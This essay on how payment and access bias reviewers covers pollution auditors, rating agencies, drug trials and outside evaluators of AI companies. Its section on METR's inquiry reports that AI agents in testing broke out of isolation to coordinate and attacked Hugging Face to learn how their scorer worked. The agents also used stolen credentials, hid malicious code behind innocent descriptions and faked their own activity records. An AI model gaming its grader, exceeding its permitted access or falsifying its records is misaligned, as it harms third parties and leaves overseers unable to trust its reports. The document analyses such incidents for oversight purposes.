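The fund's growth suggests that the money may have caused the errors. The agency had also laid off many staff in favor of the software, so going back to human review would have meant less money for the fund and paying to hire staff again. Kohl says the state knew what the program was doing and left it running. She cites the vendor's claims that the system worked as the state intended and that officials asked to turn it off only after newspapers took an interest. But the vendor had reasons to blame its client, and Kohl doesn't show that the agency itself profited, because she doesn't trace the money from the fund into its budget.

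Poor design, such as averaging wages badly and treating silence as guilt, explains most of the errors without the need to assume a profit motive. The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that human review prevented many false findings, although the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest.

I think bad design produced the errors, and money probably made them less urgent to fix. I doubt the agency would have taken 22 months to stop the false findings if they had cost it $60 million. The risk of losing money also helped to correct the errors. The federal government could have withheld $100 million from Michigan if the state didn't re-examine the cases, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*.

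### The government's cut of AI chip sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20, an AI chip, to China without a license. In July it told the company it would grant the licenses. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive had bargained him down. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, there in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

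The August deal was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export license applications. For the H200, the administration used an import duty, which has a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips under a law that allows tariffs for national security. H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the US government can charge the duty when they enter the country.

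It's hard to tell whether the money affected the approvals. The July reversal came before the August announcement, Nvidia had lobbied hard, and the administration was also in trade talks with China. But the payment doesn't address the danger that was supposed to justify the ban. A chip that would help the Chinese military will help it just as much after Nvidia has paid 25 percent, so the charge reduces the risk only if it makes the chips so expensive that China buys fewer of them.

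Unlike police forfeiture proceeds, the chip duty goes to the Treasury, not to the Commerce Department bureau that reviews export licenses. If Nvidia sold $10 billion worth of H200s to China, the government would collect $2.5 billion, roughly ten times the bureau's annual budget. If the bureau kept that money, it would find it very hard to refuse licenses. But the same sum is less than 0.05% of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year.

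Sending the money to the Treasury therefore protects the judgment of the bureau's staff, but much less so when the president negotiates the payment himself, because he can claim credit for the revenue and the staff work for him. Collecting money can also become a mission for an agency that cannot spend it, as happened at the federal oil regulator, which collected royalties from the companies it policed.

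### Public stakes in AI companies

By mid-2026 the administration was discussing a more lasting claim on AI profits. In June, the administration and OpenAI were reportedly in talks about a government stake in the company but hadn't settled the details, according to Chen (2026) in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI*. A report followed in early July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. OpenAI wanted to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over whether Americans should share in the industry's profits, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*. Such a stake could create regulatory conflicts, as Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

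The case for a government stake in AI companies is reasonable. If AI makes its owners very rich while other people lose their jobs, it would be good for the public to be among the owners. Shares can also capture gains that taxes miss, because a company that reports no profit pays no tax on profits even if its value triples. A government shareholder might also be able to demand safety, and it has more reason than private shareholders to care about accidents, because the public suffers the harm as well as the fall in the share price.

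I find the safety argument weak. A 5 percent shareholder can't usually make a company do much, whereas a government can pass a law. A stake might get officials better information, but they could require that by law too.

A government that owns part of an AI company would profit from its own leniency. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and the government holds a 5 percent stake, worth $50 billion. If a safety agency delays the company's best model and the share price falls by 10 percent, the government loses $5 billion on paper. It gets that money back, and perhaps more, by allowing the release.

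One reply is that governments already have this problem. The U.S. Treasury takes 21 percent of a corporation's taxable profits, and few people conclude that the government can't regulate corporations. A 5 percent stake would give the government a claim on 5 percent of the remaining 79 percent, or about 4 percent of the profits. That would add fairly little to what it already gains when the AI industry does well.

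But the tax applies to every company, while the stake would be in one. If a safety ruling drives customers from OpenAI to a competitor that is just as profitable, the Treasury collects about the same tax, but the government's shares lose value. So a stake in one company mainly gives the government a reason to favor it over its rivals. Equal stakes in all the big AI companies would reduce the favoritism but give the government more to lose from rules that slow the whole industry.

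Who holds the shares also matters. If an independent fund with no say over safety rules held the shares, the reviewers' budgets would not depend on them, though a president who wanted their value to rise could still pressure the reviewers. If the dividends paid for the government's AI safety testing, the testers would be in much the same position as a police department that relies on the cars it seizes.

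## Reviewers chosen and paid by those they review

Most private reviewers are paid by the party they review. A company hires the accountants who check its books, and a borrower pays the agency that rates its bonds. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they know of, the audited party directly hires the auditor.

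This auditee-pays model gives reviewers a reason to please their clients, and it also lets clients pick lenient reviewers in the first place.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India with some of the country's dirtiest rivers. Its Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court thought that inspections were failing, so it ordered each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

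The court anticipated the conflict of interest. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report. The board still considered the audit reports useless and only skimmed them. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average (at 50 rupees to the dollar), and some auditors would reportedly sell a report for $200. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so auditors were presumably skipping many of them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, and lost.

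Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to try a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
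2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900 per audit, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

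Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, and found that the auditors had been making numbers up. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, with a huge share of readings just below it. The repeat readings put 59 percent of the same plants over the limit.

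| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

It seems that auditors who hadn't measured anything wrote down a number a little under the limit, even for some plants that would have passed easily. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, while the repeat readings did not and showed more very clean plants. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants cleaned up just enough to pass, or if industry had persuaded the government to set the limit where plants could barely meet it, but then the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

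Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so the drop wasn't due to more honest firms signing up for the new system.

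Plants responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense, since the board threatens closure or cuts off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant is less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeds the limit tenfold.

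The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on false reports. Part of the estimated drop comes from a few heavily polluting plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They also estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive."

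It's also impossible to say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the new rules were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have worked alone. If the pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the plant. If the auditor is randomly assigned but nobody repeats the readings, the plant can offer a bribe.

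There is some evidence that the checking and the bonus each had effects of their own. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients, even though the plants still paid the auditors. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are only suggestive. Higher pay probably did little by itself. The new fee was $420 above the usual price, but honest measurement cost about $520 more than skipping it, so an auditor could have made more money by keeping the raise and continuing to invent readings.

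In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for favorable auditors. In Gujarat, such shopping seems to have made auditors less diligent as well as less honest, because an auditor who has agreed on the result beforehand can charge less by skipping the work.

### Bond ratings before and after a switch

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a few years when the two best-known American agencies charged different groups. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and according to the paper, Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

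When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond solves the selection problem, since it doesn't matter whether weak borrowers prefer a lenient agency if both agencies rate them. It also controls for anything that affected both agencies, such as a recession. The main remaining worry is that something else changed at S&P in 1974, such as its methods or management. But S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. A new method might well have treated weak borrowers differently, which could explain the pattern in credit quality, but it's harder to think of an innocent explanation for the pattern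 in fees.

The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. Perhaps S&P was too harsh when investors paid, and issuers gave it better information once they were customers. Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies that help a little. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency, one that sold and issued ratings of complex debt and one that monitored those ratings afterwards. The monitors' judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors, and found a larger gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. So there is decent evidence that issuer payment raises ratings, and some evidence that the higher ratings are less accurate.

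### Whether reviewers know they are leaning

An auditor who makes up a pollution reading knows it is false, but a lot of reviewing depends on judgment. For example, if a sports shop sells lifetime memberships for $70, an accountant has to judge how much of that money should count as this year's revenue. An accountant who wants to keep the shop as a client might sincerely arrive at a generous answer.

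*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't realize how much a conflict of interest has compromised them, and calls this "moral seduction."

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases where the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

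This difference is modest and only just statistically significant, but the auditors had very little reason to favor either side. The client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. They also had reasons to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias."

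A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients a public report, then wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

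Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers admitted that their role had probably influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers guessed that it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some advisers got a flat fee, some got a share of their client's gains, and some depended on the client to award them future business. All three groups' valuations favored their clients. In a third experiment, every adviser got a flat fee and some never met their clients, but the private valuations still differed by about $5 million depending on which side the adviser worked for.

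If Moore and colleagues are right, a flat fee won't make reviewers neutral while they work for the client. Codes of ethics and fraud penalties may not help much either, because they assume people can choose to be objective. But the result on payment is weak evidence. The 56 advisers were split between two sides and three kinds of pay, which left only about nine in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The advisers may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had just told their clients, and none risked a lawsuit for being wrong.

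In Gujarat, by contrast, accuracy seems to have improved when auditors could earn money from it. This is probably because the Gujarat auditors had instruments and could be accurate by reporting a reading, whereas the advisers had only their own judgment, which they had just been using on a client's behalf. Paying for accuracy should therefore work better when answers can be measured, while for questions of judgment it probably matters more whom the reviewer works for.

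### Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Medicine has produced far more evidence on payment than any other field, though most of it concerns researchers, not auditors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and others for Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, brought together 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with different funders. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

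| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

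A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the evidence for this as moderate quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms is so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from it.

Sloppy methods don't seem to be the reason. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias the standard checks can't detect.

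Some of the gap may not be bias. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists explanations from a 2003 review by Lexchin and others, including that companies fund trials of drugs they already think are better than the competition. This would make sense, since large trials are expensive. If 64 percent of the drugs companies choose to test really work, compared with 50 percent of those other funders choose, honest trials would give a ratio of 1.28.

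Other explanations involve choices that favor the sponsor without anyone falsifying data. A company can test its drug at a higher dose than the rival drug, or compare it with a placebo, which is usually easier to beat than a good existing treatment. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that, among 157 trials in three leading medical journals, those funded by industry were more likely to use a placebo or no comparison treatment. Companies can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. *Pitfalls and Safeguards* mentions a company that tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine was no better than a placebo.

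Sponsors often do more than pay, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the money. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Industry funded 95 of them, but only 20 of those disclosed the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor supplied the drug, analyzed data or helped to write the paper. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry money, compared with 80 percent of those that also had other funding. The difference was similar when trials with an industry employee as an author were compared with those without one.

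Industry funding doesn't always go with more favorable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies and found lower efficacy estimates in the industry-funded ones, even when it compared only studies with blinded investigators. One possible reason is that a sponsor's interest depends on how it plans to use the results. A company choosing which drug to develop loses a lot of money if it relies on a misleading animal study, while an academic can publish a striking result.

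Selection probably explains a good part of the 1.27, though nobody knows how much. It can't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agree less well with their own results, because choosing a promising drug should improve both. This mismatch is better evidence of bias than the 1.27, although it comes from only six papers.

### Fees that the law requires

Statutory fees are a different kind of tie. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. A company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its application to another American regulator, and the agency doesn't have to return the fee if it rejects the application. So the fee itself gives the FDA little reason to approve any particular drug.

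But in return for the fees, which let it hire more reviewers, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for its decisions. Critics had complained for years that it was too slow. Congress had to renew the law, and did so in 1997, 2002 and 2007, so the agency had a reason to keep legislators and drug companies satisfied with its speed. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

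In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Examples included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA disputed the finding. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency rushed out its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, pointed out that the FDA could always refuse approval if it doubted a drug's safety. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them.

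The FDA's figures don't settle the matter, because withdrawals are so rare that a real increase could easily fail to reach statistical significance. A few drugs could also create an apparent increase by chance, so it makes sense to look at other safety problems too. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) did this for a longer run of approvals in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush may have cut short late discussions, including those about labels and warnings.

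The 2008 study found that drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than those approved after it. Difficult drugs naturally take longer to review, so more of them will be approved close to a deadline, but this doesn't fully explain the result. If it did, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as risky, since they took even longer to review.

Still, the finding is mostly about time pressure. Congress could have charged the fees without setting deadlines, or it could have paid the reviewers out of taxes and imposed the same deadlines, which would probably have caused the same rush. Fees, deadlines and new staff were introduced together in 1992, so these studies can't show whether depending on industry money makes FDA reviewers more lenient. Nor do they show that the deadlines were a mistake, because faster decisions also get good drugs to sick people sooner.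 They do show how a fee can affect safety through the deadlines attached to it, even when the fee is the same whatever the reviewers decide.

### How well each design isolates payment

The table ranks the evidence by how well it separates the effect of payment from the effects of who reviews what, the reviewer's reputation, and the amount of work or time involved.

| Rank and evidence | Selection | Reputation | Workload |
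|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adviser experiments (Moore and colleagues) | Random assignment removes it | Advisers had almost none at stake | Everyone did the same task |
| 2. Bond ratings (Jiang and colleagues) | Both agencies rated the same bonds | Both had one to protect, but S&P's may have changed | May have changed at S&P along with its income |
| 3. Gujarat audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Random assignment removes it | Leniency stopped attracting clients at the same time as payment changed | Auditors did more work, for more money and under more checks |
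| 4. Drug and device studies (Cochrane) | Companies choose which products to test | Varies between studies | Varies between studies |
| 5. Drug-review deadlines (Carpenter and colleagues) | Difficult drugs may take longer | The same agency made every decision | Time pressure is the main thing the study measures |

The studies are ordered by how well they isolate the effect of payment, not by how useful they are. The adviser experiments come first because they varied pay and almost nothing else, but they were small and offered strangers a few dollars. The Gujarat study comes third, but it is the best guide for anyone designing a review system because it tested a workable reform on real auditors and checked their reports against a second measurement. Isolating the effect of payment there would require assigning auditors at random and repeating readings at every plant, while varying only whether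 the plant or the pool paid. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts of the reform separately.

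## How outside evaluators of AI companies are funded

METR and Transluce, two of the best-known outside evaluators of AI companies, take no fee from OpenAI for reviewing it. This avoids the most obvious problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors, who relied on the plants they audited for their income. But the evaluators still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and internal records.

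### Who they are and what they receive

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would send "embedded assessors" to work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Most of its funding comes from donations. It received about $17 million through a philanthropic initiative, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026, it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. The supporters it lists include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small amount from advising the European AI Office.

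METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free computing from them. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier policy that allowed donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of METR's funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

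The nonprofit research lab Transluce and its staff will take no payment for a six-week pilot that starts in December, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

Apollo Research studies whether AI systems scheme, which means hiding their real aims from the people in charge of them. It started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, and its website now also advertises a product called Watcher. Selling a product can make an evaluator less dependent on donors, but it creates a new financial tie if its customers include companies it evaluates. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access OpenAI is giving Apollo. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company, examining models during training, testing and internal use.

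Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). If Anthropic still holds its shares, a harsh review of OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's owners, so this tie might make Goodfire stricter with OpenAI rather than more lenient.

### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

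In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigate what the agents had done. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

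The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some faked parts of their own activity records, and the investigators found small-scale fakery in roughly 7 percent of the records they examined.

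METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits, which the researchers spent on AI agents that read the records. That is less than 1 percent of the $71 million METR had just raised, so it could probably have paid for the credits itself. Other evaluators already get money for computing from donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a July 2026 grant of $600,000 for computing from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

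The credits also differed from cash because they were for OpenAI's own models. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers warned that their understanding of the attack might be too charitable as a result. With $400,000 in cash, they might have used another company's model, although OpenAI might not have let them give it the records.

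OpenAI's rate limits, which control how fast a customer can use a model, probably mattered more than the price. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens (small chunks of text) per minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The researchers had about 1,300 records to get through, many of them millions of tokens long, so they would have read much less under a lower limit.

### Why an adverse report doesn't rule out influence

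METR's report is weak evidence against capture, even though OpenAI supplied resources and the report did not clear the company. OpenAI had already made the attack public, so any evaluator that denied it would have lost its reputation. As with the approval rule, a tie to the company is more likely to affect less clear-cut decisions, such as which questions to ask and how strongly to word the answers.

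The inquiry's scope was narrow. On July 28 METR published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation of such an incident should answer. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled ones from METR's list, but the agreement left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The inquiry covered events only through July 13, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems.

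OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. It had, because so many of the tasks were impossible. Any investigator might have wanted to know this, but the question was also convenient for OpenAI, since some of the blame falls on the test.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also made some changes to the draft's emphasis and tone after OpenAI gave feedback.

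METR acknowledged in a footnote that its researchers knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The researchers stand by their substantive conclusions. Evaluators rarely admit this kind of influence, and the admission is more direct evidence of it than funding figures could provide.

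The researchers had a public-spirited reason for restraint, because the public would learn less about the next incident if companies stopped letting investigators in. But METR also needs good relations with companies to do its work, as it acknowledges. Either motive would lead to the same gentle edits, so the footnote doesn't show that METR was protecting itself. An outsider can't tell which motive led to the edits, and perhaps METR can't either.

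A commenter on the LessWrong forum argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* independent at all, because METR's free credits and future invitations depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter is right about the dependence, but the conclusion is too strong, since the report contains a lot that OpenAI would have preferred not to see published.

METR doesn't seem to have lost access so far by reporting bad news. When it told OpenAI that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them more. In October METR reported new vulnerabilities it had found during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. The difference in renewal rates between favorable and adverse reports, which is part of the formula for the gain from approval, therefore looks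 small here. But this evidence comes from one evaluator and one company, and OpenAI would have looked very bad if it had dropped METR that autumn.

### Access as a currency

Evaluators used to agree to confidentiality in exchange for access to models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to reveal its findings outside the companies, and it asked people not to say that it had audited the models.

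The terms have improved since then, but METR now has more to lose if a company stops cooperating. Of the 14 posts listed on its updates page between January and early November 2026, eight are tests or reviews of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, monitoring systems or risk reports. METR couldn't have done most of those eight without the company's cooperation.

Losing access can also mean losing donations. An evaluator might charge companies nothing and get $10 million a year from donors, $8 million of it from people who give because the evaluator can see inside AI companies. If a harsh report lowered its chance of being invited back from 90 to 70 percent, it would lose an expected $1.6 million a year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* gives philanthropic grants full marks, which is sensible for the current grant, but a company may still influence the next one.

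Career prospects can have a similar effect, because an evaluator's staff know that the companies they review could offer them much better-paid jobs. Barnes wrote that METR found it hard to raise enough money to recruit, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

The best evaluations need the most access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on company procedures that outsiders can't see from a public website, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator that tests only public models could publish anything without fear of losing access, but it would miss most of these risks.

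Evaluators have some bargaining power. A company that wants the public to trust its safety claims needs somebody credible to check them. METR has worked with five of the big developers, so no single company can end its work. Evaluators can also publicize how companies treat them. Transluce plans to report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions, which makes it more embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse reasonable requests.

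### What companies can keep out of a report

Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators in an October 2026 post, *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff at METR, one of the evaluators, get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep from the public |
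|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on site and about 1,300 agent records, but no use of the main model involved | Any nonpublic information except the inquiry's broad scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nonpublic information, and all results about internal-only models |
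| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Confidential information, though Apollo can explain the conditions it worked under |

The most worrying rule in the table bars Transluce from publishing anything it learns about a model that OpenAI hasn't released, even though Transluce has editorial control of its report. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If METR had worked under the same rule in August, it would have had to leave out most of what it found.

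Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This is a useful safeguard against executives who want to hide a problem, but it doesn't help customers or governments learn about it.

Delaying a report is another way to soften it. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, and the principles it published for them in September include time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay could also postpone bad news until after a product launch, and most findings about how a company trains or supervises its models wouldn't help an attacker.

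OpenAI also has more control over who sees what. It approves individual Transluce staff and decides on their requests for further access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the November terms don't do that, but still thinks it is good news that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators in. AI safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint about the terms. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

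Anthropic's terms for METR look better on nearly every point. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government. Anthropic can decide not to have METR back if it dislikes the findings, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

### A benchmark with a hidden sponsor

The FrontierMath case shows why funding terms need to be public. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

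OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of math problems, but Epoch's contract initially prevented it from disclosing this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the arrangement.

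Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10 percent, but the model version, computing power and set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's announcement. The secrecy was still harmful, because readers in December had no reason to ask the obvious questions about the score. Epoch's funding page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

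### The forum's conditions and their critics

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms so that they don't each have to negotiate alone. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. The forum is a group of evaluation organizations, and the letter asks frontier AI companies to meet five conditions:

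1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and control their own reports. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
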